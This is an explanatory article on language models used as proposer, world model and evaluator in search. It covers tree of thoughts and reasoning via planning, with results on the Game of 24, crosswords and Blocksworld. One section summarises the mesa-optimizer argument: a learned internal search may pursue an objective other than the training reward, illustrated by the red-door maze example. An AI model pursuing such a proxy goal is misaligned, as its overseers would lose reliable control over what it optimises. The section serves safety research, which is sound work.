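# Language models as world model and evaluator in search, and whether the search moves inside the model

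## The parts of a search and where a language model fits

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. Search is a much older technique in artificial intelligence, in which a program generates options, works out where each one leads, compares the results and continues from the better ones. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving this way in the 1950s, as movement through a tree of partial solutions, and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. In such systems, the model suggests the options, predicts where they lead and rates the results. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold, determines when to call it and what to do with its outputs.

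Newer models write long passages of reasoning in which they try an approach, reject it and try another, without a scaffold. Judging whether training has taught them to run the search themselves requires being clear about what the parts of a search are.

### One puzzle and its parts

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The *state* is the set of numbers still available, and an *action* is one operation on two of them. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, subtracting 9 from 13 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Subtracting 4 from 10 then leaves 4 and 6, and multiplying those gives 24.

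A program that searches for a solution needs four parts. The *proposer* suggests candidate actions from a state. The *world model* predicts the state that follows from a state and an action. The *evaluator* scores states or candidates, and the *selection rule* uses those scores to determine what the program keeps, expands or returns. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) writes the proposer as a probability distribution $p(a \mid s)$ over actions $a$ in state $s$, and the world model as a distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$ over next states $s'$. Both come from a single language model given two different prompts.

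A search needs a proposer because without one it has nothing to rate. In this puzzle, code could propose the steps, since each pair of numbers allows at most six results and there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete lines of play. Nobody can list all the possible next steps of a mathematical proof in that way, so a language model is useful for proposing them.

Without a world model, the program has chosen "13 − 9" but doesn't have the remaining numbers, so it can't score the position or propose a second step. If the model wrongly records 13 − 9 as 5, the program continues from 4, 5 and 10, which cannot make 24, and a good first step looks worthless. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, describe a common failure of this type in block-stacking problems, in which the model lists moves without describing the arrangement of blocks after each one, and the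 plan often runs into impossible positions.

Without an evaluator, the program has no way to rank the opening 13 − 9 above 4 + 9, even though 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. It could still enumerate all 3,888 lines without scoring any intermediate position, but it would need a test at the end to recognise a solution, and that test is an evaluator. With an evaluator but no selection rule, the program would accumulate proposals, predictions and scores that have no effect on what it does next.

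Evaluators vary widely in quality. A *sound verifier* is a checker, usually a program, that never accepts a wrong solution. For the Game of 24, it takes only a few lines of code. An *LLM-as-judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, and it can rate wrong answers too high and right ones too low. Yao and colleagues had their model label positions "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Hao and colleagues tried several scores, including the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether a reasoning step was correct.

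The world model can also seem to disappear when *state* means just the text so far, as it often does, for example in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). An action then adds one more step to that text. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such transitions as deterministic, since each added step yields exactly one new text. That is true of the text, but the language model still has to predict the action's result as it writes the step, and the prediction can be wrong. The line "13 − 9 = 5" can be added to the text like any other, but it describes a position that the subtraction cannot produce.

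### Ways of sampling and searching

The simplest method, *chain of thought*, does not compare alternatives. The model writes intermediate steps $z_1, \dots, z_n$ before its answer, sampling each from $p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$, where $x$ is the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) classifies this as a greedy method, one that takes the best-looking step and discards the alternatives. The label is slightly inaccurate, because a sampled step need not be the best-looking one.

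*Self-consistency* draws several chains independently and returns the most frequent final answer. It uses agreement among the chains in place of a separate evaluator. The method needs answers that can match, and two correct proofs seldom match word for word. It also fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong, however many chains it draws.

*Best-of-n* samples n complete answers and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. Its accuracy can't exceed *coverage*, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that is right one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. Best-of-n reaches that figure only if the evaluator picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

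Tree searches apply the evaluator earlier, to partial solutions. In *breadth-first search*, as Yao and colleagues used it, the program generates several next steps from each state it has kept, scores all the resulting states, keeps the best few and repeats one level deeper. (Textbook breadth-first search keeps every state at a level; the version with a limit is usually called beam search.) *Depth-first search* follows the most promising step until it reaches a final answer or a state that scores below some threshold. It then *backtracks*, meaning it returns to an earlier state and tries another step.

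*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows its tree by repeated simulated runs. Each run walks down the existing tree to its edge, adds new states there, plays on from one of them to an ending and then uses the reward to update the value of every step along the path. On the way down, the usual rule picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts the times the search has tried that action, and $w$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the search has visited a state ten times. It has tried one action eight times with a value of 0.6 and another twice with a value of 0.5. With $w = 1$ the totals are about 1.14 and 1.57, so the less-tried action goes next. A single misleading score therefore matters less than it does in depth-first search, where it can end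 a line for good.

None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) does. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, sample many attempts, run an automatic check on each final answer and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Wei and colleagues point out that "reward" means different things in search and in reinforcement learning. In search, a reward guides work on one problem and then has no further effect, while in reinforcement learning it changes the model lastingly. The check covers only the final answer, so training can strengthen any habit of writing that tends to come before correct answers, including *self-verification*, in which the model checks its own results. A *base model* has learned to predict text and has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement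 learning. A *reasoning model* has been trained further, often with RLVR, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

### Three places where the loop can run

The loop is the repeated cycle of proposing, predicting, scoring and selecting. It can run in code outside the model, in the model's written chain of thought, or in the network's activations. These cases are easy to confuse because a system may produce the same correct answer in all three.

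When outside code runs the search loop, it keeps the candidates in a list and sends them to the model in separate prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* lists the ingredients as a generation prompt, an evaluation prompt and an external search algorithm. If the model rates the state 10, 13 and 13 as impossible, the code deletes it and never sends it to the model again. Anyone with access to the code can read the selection rule, log every deletion or swap in a different evaluator.

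A model working alone on the same puzzle might write that 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, that these numbers are hopeless, and that it will start with 13 − 9 instead. This text appears to contain all the parts of a search, but no code forces the model to act on its own evaluation. Sampling only appends tokens, so the failed attempt stays in the text that the model reads before every later token. The model has to select through the probabilities it gives to the next tokens, so selection takes place only if writing "hopeless" makes it less likely to continue from 10, 13 and 13. If it would have moved to 13 − 9 anyway, the evaluation did not affect the choice.

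Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, call this kind of process in-context search. They represent it as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

where $q$ is the question, the $z$ terms are exploratory thoughts, the $s$ terms are the steps of the finished solution and $a$ is the answer. Textbooks print the finished steps and leave out the exploration, so on their account ordinary training text contains few examples of the search that produced a hard proof. There are several ways to supply it. *Rethinking the Unsolvable* (2025) discusses prompts whose worked examples imitate a search algorithm, which lead the model to explore several paths within a single query. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes training on the recorded steps of A*, a classical algorithm that ranks states by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost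 remaining. RLVR supplies no examples of search at all, and any searching has to arise from the reward.

The remaining place is inside a single *forward pass*, the one run through the network's layers that produces one token. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, the activations. A search here would have to represent several candidates in those numbers, compare them and settle on one before the final layer, and none of it would appear in the text. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps such a search could take. Xiang and colleagues give an example of how tight the limit can be. The expression

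$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x}-\frac{1}{x}$$

equals 1 at $x=\pi$, as it does wherever it is defined, yet in early 2025 they found that GPT-4o and Claude never got it right when answering directly. Instructions to work step by step improved results considerably. Every written token brings another forward pass, and the text carries intermediate results from one pass to the next. The example concerns algebra rather than search, and newer models may well manage it in one go, but the constraint of fixed depth applies to both.

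The three can also be combined. A scaffold might draw ten chains of thought from a reasoning model and take a majority vote. Code then selects among the answers, while the model may or may not be searching within each chain. A higher score for the whole system is weak evidence of where the selection happened.

### Why alignment researchers ask

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) prompted much of the interest in this question. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches over possible weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*.

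Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The safety concern is that developers choose the reward used in training but do not directly choose the objective that a learned search would use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would search competently for the furniture instead of the doors.

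In the terms used above, the objective corresponds to the evaluator, and the search to the proposer and selection rule together. A scaffold containing a language model seems to qualify as an optimizer as a whole, but the network alone need not, because the selection rule is in the code. Hubinger and colleagues mainly had in mind search in activations. One of their examples is TreeQN, a game-playing network that runs a tree search over its internal representation of the game. Its designers built that search in by hand, so TreeQN shows that a network can contain a search, but not whether training would produce one unaided. Written reasoning is harder to classify because the search, if there is one, passes through text that the model both writes and reads, and the 2019 definition does not really settle whether that counts as internal.

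The definition is also strict. Hubinger and colleagues treat humans as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, but it is doubtful that any part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that the rest maximises. A small network that does no search can still learn to pursue the wrong target. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

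Why would training produce a search at all? Their main argument is that search pays when tasks vary, and they give a toy model of it. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task, each needing its own policy. Training has a total optimization power $P$, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search on each task costs $f(x)$, and the rest of $P$ goes into tuning, spread over all the tasks. Each task then receives

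$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For example, if $f(x)=x^2$, the best choice is $x=N/2$, provided $P$ is large enough. More search at run time is better when tasks are more varied. They acknowledge that the model rests on strong assumptions, including that nothing learned for one kind of task helps with another.

They also give a reason to expect the opposite. Training proceeds by small improvements, and a half-built search may bring no benefit, much as the program above gained nothing from scores without a selection rule. Scaffolds weaken this objection somewhat, because in them a language model can already propose, predict and rate when prompted, even if imperfectly, so training may only need to add the selection. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coding a search such as MCTS into a system reduces what it would gain from learning its own. If so, a model trained inside a scaffold would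 gain less from learning the loop than a model trained with RLVR on its chain of thought alone, where no outside code does the selecting.

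## Demonstration: tree of thoughts

Yao and colleagues built tree of thoughts (ToT) around GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and ran the whole selection loop in code outside the model. They tested it on the Game of 24, a creative-writing exercise and 5 × 5 crosswords.

### Four design choices

Yao and colleagues call the unit of the search a *thought*. The user should choose a size small enough that the model can produce several good and different thoughts, and large enough that it can judge where each one leads. In the Game of 24 a thought is one equation, in the crossword it is one word, and in the writing exercise it is a plan for the whole passage.

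The user also chooses how to generate thoughts. The program can send the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which works well for writing plans because they rarely match. Independent samples of a short equation would often be identical, so for the Game of 24 the program requests a list in a single call, which lets the model take its earlier entries into account. Some duplication remains. In Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walkthrough that reprints the original prompts, GPT-4 listed seven first steps for 1, 1, 1 and 8, and four of them left the same numbers, 1, 1 and 8.

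To evaluate states, the program can prompt the model to rate each one separately, with a number or a label, or show it all the candidates and have it vote for the best. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as coherence. In the writing exercise, the task was to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of four given, unrelated sentences. The program sampled five plans, took five votes and kept the winner, then sampled five passages based on that plan and repeated the vote.

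For the search algorithm, Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search on the Game of 24 and writing, where the tree is at most a few levels deep. They used depth-first search on crosswords, which can take ten words to fill.

### The two algorithms, line by line

The breadth-first program takes a puzzle $x$, a proposer $G$ that returns up to $k$ thoughts for a state, an evaluator $V$, a number of levels $T$, and a breadth $b$, the number of states to keep at each level.

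1. Start with a set that holds only the puzzle, $S_0=\{x\}$.
2. At level $t$, ask $G$ for thoughts from every state in $S_{t-1}$ and append each thought to the state it came from. The results are the candidates $S'_t$.
3. Ask $V$ for a score $V_t(s)$ for every candidate $s$.
4. Keep the $b$ candidates with the highest scores and delete the others:

$$S_t=\arg\max_{S\subset S'_t,\ |S|=b}\ \sum_{s\in S}V_t(s)$$

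5. After level $T$, take the highest-scoring state and ask the model to write out the answer from it.

Line 4 is the entire selection rule. The program never restores a deleted state, so it does not backtrack. Its only protection against a scoring error is that it keeps several states, so a good state with a low score still survives as long as fewer than $b$ others score higher.

The depth-first program takes a single state $s$ at level $t$, and a threshold $v_{th}$ in place of a breadth.

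1. If $t>T$, ask the model to write out an answer from $s$, record it and stop.
2. Otherwise ask $G$ for up to $k$ thoughts and sort them, most promising first.
3. Append the next thought to $s$ and score the new state $s'$.
4. If the score is above $v_{th}$, run this whole procedure on $s'$ at level $t+1$. If not, drop $s'$ and everything that would have followed from it, which is called *pruning*.
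5. Go back to line 3 until no thoughts remain.

The program backtracks when a run of the procedure on $s'$ ends and the run that started it continues with its next thought, so it needs no separate instruction to backtrack. The threshold is absolute, so a single score that is too low removes a state even if all the alternatives are worse.

### A game from start to finish

Take 4, 9, 10 and 13 again. Each operation leaves one number fewer, so the search has three levels. Yao and colleagues kept five states at each level and had GPT-4 rate every thought three times. The first call shows the model one worked list of next steps for another puzzle, followed by the four numbers. Suppose the model answers with these eight steps:

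| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | no |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | no |

The evaluator gets the numbers left, but not the last column, and rates each line three times, which makes 24 ratings. The code that Yao and colleagues released counts "sure" as 20, "maybe" (worded "likely" in the actual prompt) as 1 and "impossible" as 0.001, and adds up the three ratings for each line. One "sure" therefore outweighs three "maybes". Suppose the four good states each get at least one "sure", and the dead end 5, 10, 13 gets three "maybes". Those five states go forward as long as the other dead ends score below 3.

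At the second level the program makes five proposing calls, one for each state it kept. From 4, 4 and 10 the useful step is 10 − 4, from 6, 9 and 13 it is 13 − 9, from 3, 4 and 9 it is 9 − 3, and from 4, 13 and 19 it is 19 − 13. All four steps leave 4 and 6. The program keeps the results as four separate states because each was reached by different steps, and the fifth place goes to a pair that cannot make 24, such as 8 and 10. The five states therefore contain only two different pairs. At the third level 4 × 6 gives 24, and a last call turns the steps into one expression, for example (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

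The same model call proposes a step and predicts the state it produces, writing both in the form "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". The Hugging Face walkthrough shows a one-line function that extracts the numbers after "left:" and puts them into the next prompt. The function does no arithmetic, so a wrong subtraction passes into the search, and anyone measuring the components separately would count the error as a bad proposal.

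The evaluator also tries to solve the puzzle while rating it. Its prompt contains eight worked ratings, several of which go through combinations until one reaches 24. When the model rates three remaining numbers this way, it is trying to finish the puzzle in writing, so three ratings give it three attempts. Even in this early scaffold, then, the model did a little of the search in its own text. It had less to work out in this particular game, because one of the worked ratings is 4, 4 and 10, marked "sure" with the solution attached. The middle label, "likely", is crude. The prompt applies it both to 5, 6, 6, which can make 24 (5 × 6 − 6), and to 5, 7, 8, which cannot.

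### Results on 100 games

Yao and colleagues tested on numbers 901 to 1,000 of 1,362 puzzles ordered by how long people take to solve them. These are not very hard for humans, who solve 80–90% of them, taking about 10 to 15 seconds each, according to the solving statistics hosted with the puzzles on Hugging Face.

| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
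| Most frequent answer of 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, correct one picked by an oracle | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains, correct one picked by an oracle | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, one state kept | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, five states kept | 74% |

The *oracle* checks each chain against the true result, a check that tree of thoughts did not have during its search. Best of 100 chains therefore measures coverage, the share of games that at least one chain solves. If every chain had a 4% chance of solving any given game, 100 chains would have solved about 98% of the games. They solved 49%, so the successes must have been concentrated in some games, while many others had close to no chance of being solved and would have gained little from more chains.

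About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, whereas tree of thoughts compares several first equations before it continues. Even when it keeps only one state, this raises the success rate from 4% to 45%, and keeping five raises it to 74%.

Tree of thoughts generated fewer tokens per game than best of 100 chains, about 5,500 against 6,700, but it cost more. The scaffold also sends a new prompt with every call, and Yao and colleagues put its price at \$0.74 per game, against \$0.47 for the 100 chains. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) counted 51.7 model calls per puzzle in its own run of the method. Much of that work seems avoidable, since adding reusable lessons from earlier puzzles cut the calls to 11.0 and raised accuracy by 20 points. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reached 81% with fewer tokens than tree of thoughts, although it counted a game as solved if either of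 two runs succeeded.

With 100 games, chance alone gives the 74% result a margin of roughly nine points either way. A later rerun on the same games scored 69%, well within that margin, according to the notes to *tree of thought llm*, the code released by Yao's group. In *Tree-of-Experience*, the tree of thoughts baseline solved about 65%. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a much lower result from another group, 41% for tree of thoughts with GPT-4 on 100 randomly chosen games. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 33 points, and a random draw should contain more easy games than the original set. Differences in prompts or in the version of GPT-4 may explain it. Tree of thoughts still beats a single chain in all of these reruns, but at 41% it would not beat 100 chains with an oracle.

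### Which part does the work

Yao and colleagues also ran the Game of 24 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role or both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, repeated the swap with open models of 2, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Proposer | Evaluator | Games solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | Yao and colleagues |
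| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | Yao and colleagues |
| 70B | 70B | 33.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| 70B | 8B | 33.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| 70B | 2B | 10.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| 8B | 70B | 1.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| 8B | 8B | 1.3% | Chen and colleagues |

Weakening the proposer hurts performance far more than weakening the evaluator. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as evaluator lowers the success rate by ten points, which on 100 games could largely be luck, while replacing it as proposer lowers the rate by 43. Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the proposed steps. In the first two rounds, fewer than a quarter were both new and able to lead to 24, even with the largest model. With an 8B proposer, tree search did worse than asking directly for the answer, which solved 2.3% of games.

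They conclude that a small evaluator is enough once the proposer is strong. The table supports that only down to a point. With the 2B evaluator the 70B proposer solved 10.8%, practically the same as its 10.4% with plain chain of thought, so the search had lost its entire benefit. The swap also can't isolate prediction, because the proposer writes the next state too, and a model that is bad at subtraction will look like one with poor ideas. (Controlled tests of evaluator accuracy come later.)

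In the crosswords the evaluator matters more, and its mistakes are easier to see. At each state, the program works out which letters are already fixed for the remaining clues, then asks GPT-4 to suggest words with a confidence level for each. It tries the most confident suggestion first. GPT-4 then judges whether each remaining clue still has an answer that fits. If it judges any clue impossible, the program prunes that board and backtracks. The search stops after 100 steps and returns the deepest board it reached.

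On 20 puzzles, this method filled in 60% of words correctly and completed 4 puzzles, while chain of thought got 15.6% of words right and completed about 1% of puzzles. Yao and colleagues then tested the method with one component removed at a time. Without backtracking, the program kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words, and it got 20% of words right. Returning to an earlier board therefore accounts for most of the gain on this task.

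Without pruning, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, so pruning helped on average. But the unpruned search reached the correct solution in 4 puzzles, including 3 that the normal version had failed to solve within its 100 steps. The evaluator had pruned solvable boards because they contained rare or obsolete words, such as "agend", which GPT-4 classified as a misspelling of "agenda". The unpruned program output only 1 of those 4 solutions, because its rule for choosing the final board missed the others. The rule also missed solutions in the normal search, which completed 4 puzzles but would have completed 7 if an oracle had picked the best board.

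### What three chosen tasks can show

The Game of 24 results are enough to establish that a fixed model, prompted to propose and to rate, can solve, within a code-run search, many problems that it almost always fails in one pass. The experiments are weaker evidence that the method helps on problems in general, because Yao and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-4 found difficult and that divide naturally into steps. On tasks that GPT-4 already handled well, the gains were small. Tree of thoughts scored 90% against 86% for chain of thought on 100 grade-school maths problems, and 83% against 82% on a set of common-sense questions. The gain on the writing exercise was in between. Human readers preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent.

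The Game of 24 is also unusually easy to search because it has few moves, no hidden information and a fixed depth. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) measured its *width*, a term from classical planning for roughly how many facts a search must consider together to tell a useful new position from one it can discard. The average was 1.74, no game exceeded 3, and a width-based search could discard 88.2% of states. Search can work on a puzzle like this even with a rough evaluator. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where final answers can be checked reliably, which is true of this game and of much mathematics and programming, but not of most writing.

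The tree still helps in some other settings. Chen and colleagues tested logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and the 70B model scored 40% with chain of thought and 52% with the tree. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the jump from 4% to 74%.

### The same puzzle without a scaffold

Reasoning models score far above GPT-4's 4%, but results published in 2025 and 2026 differ widely on by how much. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on two sets of games, and o1 solved 73% of the easier set and 27% of the harder one. A retest in March 2025 with o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 found no considerable improvement on the harder set. Some models got stuck in seemingly endless reasoning until they crashed or gave up.

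*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, June 2025) tested three reasoning models without letting them use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of an easier set of puzzles and 65% of a harder set, o3 solved 85% and 22%, and DeepSeek R1 solved 62% and 32%. The most common mistake was to declare that a solvable puzzle had no solution, which in search terms means treating an incomplete search as complete.

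These scores aren't directly comparable to those of Yao and colleagues. Rahman and Mishra put 25 games into each prompt, and the harder list contains only 22 different puzzles. They also noticed that after a model labeled one game unsolvable, it was more likely to label later ones unsolvable too, which couldn't happen if each game had its own prompt. The easier list includes 1, 1, 1 and 24, which needs no search.

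*MIRAGE* (2026), by contrast, reports 99.2% on a public set of these puzzles for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast general-purpose model older than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model ran in a scaffold that selects ways of approaching the problem, collects an answer from each and combines them. But the scaffold used 1.13 approaches per puzzle on average, so in at least 87% of cases there was only one answer. The result comes from a single run. Still, the gap between 22% for o3 and 99% for an older, lighter model is too wide to reflect ability alone, and the way the tests presented the games probably matters a great deal. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the low scores are a poor guide to current systems. At a minimum, a model writing a single chain of thought can now reach success rates on this type of puzzle that in 2023 required code to manage the alternatives.

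Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined such chains in *ARBOR*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, play the game within 8,192 tokens, and reconstructed a tree from each transcript by recording which earlier result each step built on. The typical tree is wide and shallow, because the model tries one combination after another from the original four numbers and seldom explores any of them deeply. It often rechecks results and returns to combinations it has already rejected. A typical failed attempt ends with the model submitting an answer that rests on an invalid step, although its text already contains a correct solution. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), which put examples of worked searches into an ordinary model's prompt, describes a similar error, in which the model finds the solution but keeps searching without reporting it. Yao and colleagues' program prevents returns to a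 rejected state by deleting it, but it offers much less protection against an invalid step, because its code never checks the arithmetic either.

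## Demonstration: reasoning via planning

In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose an operation and predict its result in the same line of text. Reasoning via planning (RAP), which Hao and colleagues developed at about the same time, splits these jobs into separate calls. It prompts one model as an agent to suggest actions, and prompts the same model as a world model to predict the state each action leads to. Code then runs Monte Carlo tree search over the predicted states. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta that was much weaker than GPT-4.

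### One model, two prompts

The main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which colored blocks stand on a table or on each other and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. It can only take a *clear* block, one with nothing on top. In one example from the prompts, blue stands on yellow, while red and orange stand alone. The goal is to have blue on orange and yellow on red. Four moves achieve this: unstack blue from yellow, stack it on orange, pick up yellow, and stack it on red.

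The agent prompt, $c$, contains the rules, four solved problems like this one, and the current state and goal. Given this prompt, the language model produces a distribution $p(a \mid s, c)$ over actions. The world-model prompt, $c'$, repeats the rules, but each of its examples shows a state, one action, the changes that follow and the new state. For "Pick up the cyan block", the changes are that the hand now holds the cyan block, which is no longer on the table and no longer clear. Given this second prompt, the model produces $p(s' \mid s, a, c')$. The program then updates the state by adding the predicted new conditions and removing those that no longer hold.

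The search therefore produces a trace $(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$, whereas Hao and colleagues' chain-of-thought baseline lists only the actions. Because each state is complete, later calls can leave out the history and present the current state as a new problem with fewer moves left. Hao and colleagues give this as one reason for the method's success. Leaving out the history also carries a risk, because the prompt no longer contains earlier text that might have helped the model detect a wrong prediction.

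In other tasks, the two roles are harder to tell apart. For math word problems, the state is the set of values found so far, and an action is a sub-question, such as "How old is Mohamed?" The world model predicts the next state by calculating the answer ("30 * 2 = 60"), and one prompt serves for both roles. For logic problems, the state is a single fact, such as "Sally is an insect", and an action is a choice of rule, such as "Each insect is six-legged". The world model then draws the conclusion.

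Hao and colleagues motivate this method by arguing that language models lack an internal world model. Yet LLaMA made the predictions itself, with no change to its weights, so it could evidently predict block movements to some extent (later tests measure how accurately). When it wrote a plan directly, though, it didn't write down the state before choosing each move.

### Four kinds of reward

The search needs a score for each step, and Hao and colleagues describe four kinds. *Action likelihood* is the log probability that the model assigns to the action, given the agent prompt. *State confidence* is the share of sampled next states that match the most common prediction, so if seven of ten samples agree, the score is 0.7. *Self-evaluation* is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. A *task heuristic* is a rule that the designers write for one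 kind of problem. In Blocksworld, it counts the goal conditions that the predicted state meets and adds a very large bonus when the state meets all of them.

The reward differs by task. Blocksworld combines action likelihood with the goal count, while the logic problems use only self-evaluation. For mathematics, the reward is a weighted geometric mean, $r = r_1^{\alpha} r_2^{1-\alpha}$, where $r_1$ is the model's rating of how useful the sub-question is and $r_2$ is state confidence. With $\alpha = 0.5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. A low score for either lowers the reward, so a useful question with an unreliable answer does not rank highly.

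### The four phases of the search

Each iteration is one of the simulated runs that Monte Carlo tree search repeats, and it has four phases:

1. *Selection.* The program walks down the existing tree to its edge.
2. *Expansion.* It collects candidate actions for the state it has reached and has the model predict the state that follows from each.
3. *Simulation.* It continues from there to an ending or a depth limit, each time taking the candidate with the highest immediate reward. To save time, it leaves out expensive rewards such as state confidence, which needs many samples.
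4. *Back-propagation.* It uses the rewards along the path to update the estimated value $Q$ of every step on the way.

After the last iteration, the program has to choose one path as its answer. Taking the path from the iteration with the highest reward often worked best.

The program selects actions using the rule from the first section, called *Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees* (UCT). It takes the action with the highest $Q + w\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the current state and $n$ is the number of times the program has tried that action. The Blocksworld example above has three legal first moves. Suppose the search has visited the starting state six times, $w = 1$, and $Q$ ranges from 0 to 1.

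| First move | Times tried | $Q$ | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from yellow | 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Pick up red | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Pick up orange | 1 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.54 |

The program unstacks blue, which is the right move. It has now tried that move four times, so if the move's value stays at 0.8, its total falls to 1.50, while the total for picking up orange rises to 1.59. In the next iteration, the program therefore picks up orange, even though that move has the lowest value. With $w = 2$, it would have picked up orange before unstacking blue.

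The formula divides by zero for an action that the search has never tried. The usual remedy is to try every action once before comparing them, but this would use up most of the 10 or 20 iterations available. Hao and colleagues instead estimate the value of an untried action from an immediate reward that is quick to compute, so the model's own scoring of actions largely determines which ones the search tries first.

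They also run only one simulation from each new state. *MASTER* (2025), which proposes a rival search method, questions whether a single run can approximate the real reward and says it is unclear how much, if anything, the simulations contribute. Repeated iterations revise the estimates somewhat, but every simulation relies on the model's predictions, so running more would not correct a systematic error about how blocks move.

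### Blocksworld and the comparison with GPT-4

Hao and colleagues grouped the problems by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. There were 30 two-step, 57 four-step and 114 six-step problems.

| Method | 2-step | 4-step | 6-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain of thought | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 chains correct | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, one chain of thought | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
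| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 iterations | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

"Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model" reports that LLaMA-33B with RAP surpasses GPT-4 by 33% in relative terms, based on average success rates of about 64% and 48% over all 201 problems. On the six-step problems, which make up more than half of the set, LLaMA-33B with RAP solves about 48 and GPT-4 about 46, a lead of only about two problems.

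The two models also had very different budgets. GPT-4 wrote one plan per problem, while LLaMA ran 20 iterations, each with further calls to predict states and score moves, before the program picked a plan. With 10 iterations, LLaMA's average drops to 54%, the relative gain shrinks to about 13%, and GPT-4 is well ahead on the six-step problems. Hao and colleagues did not report results for GPT-4 with 20 attempts or inside the same search. The results show that a weaker model with a lot of search can match one attempt by a stronger model on this puzzle, but not which approach makes better use of a given amount of computing.

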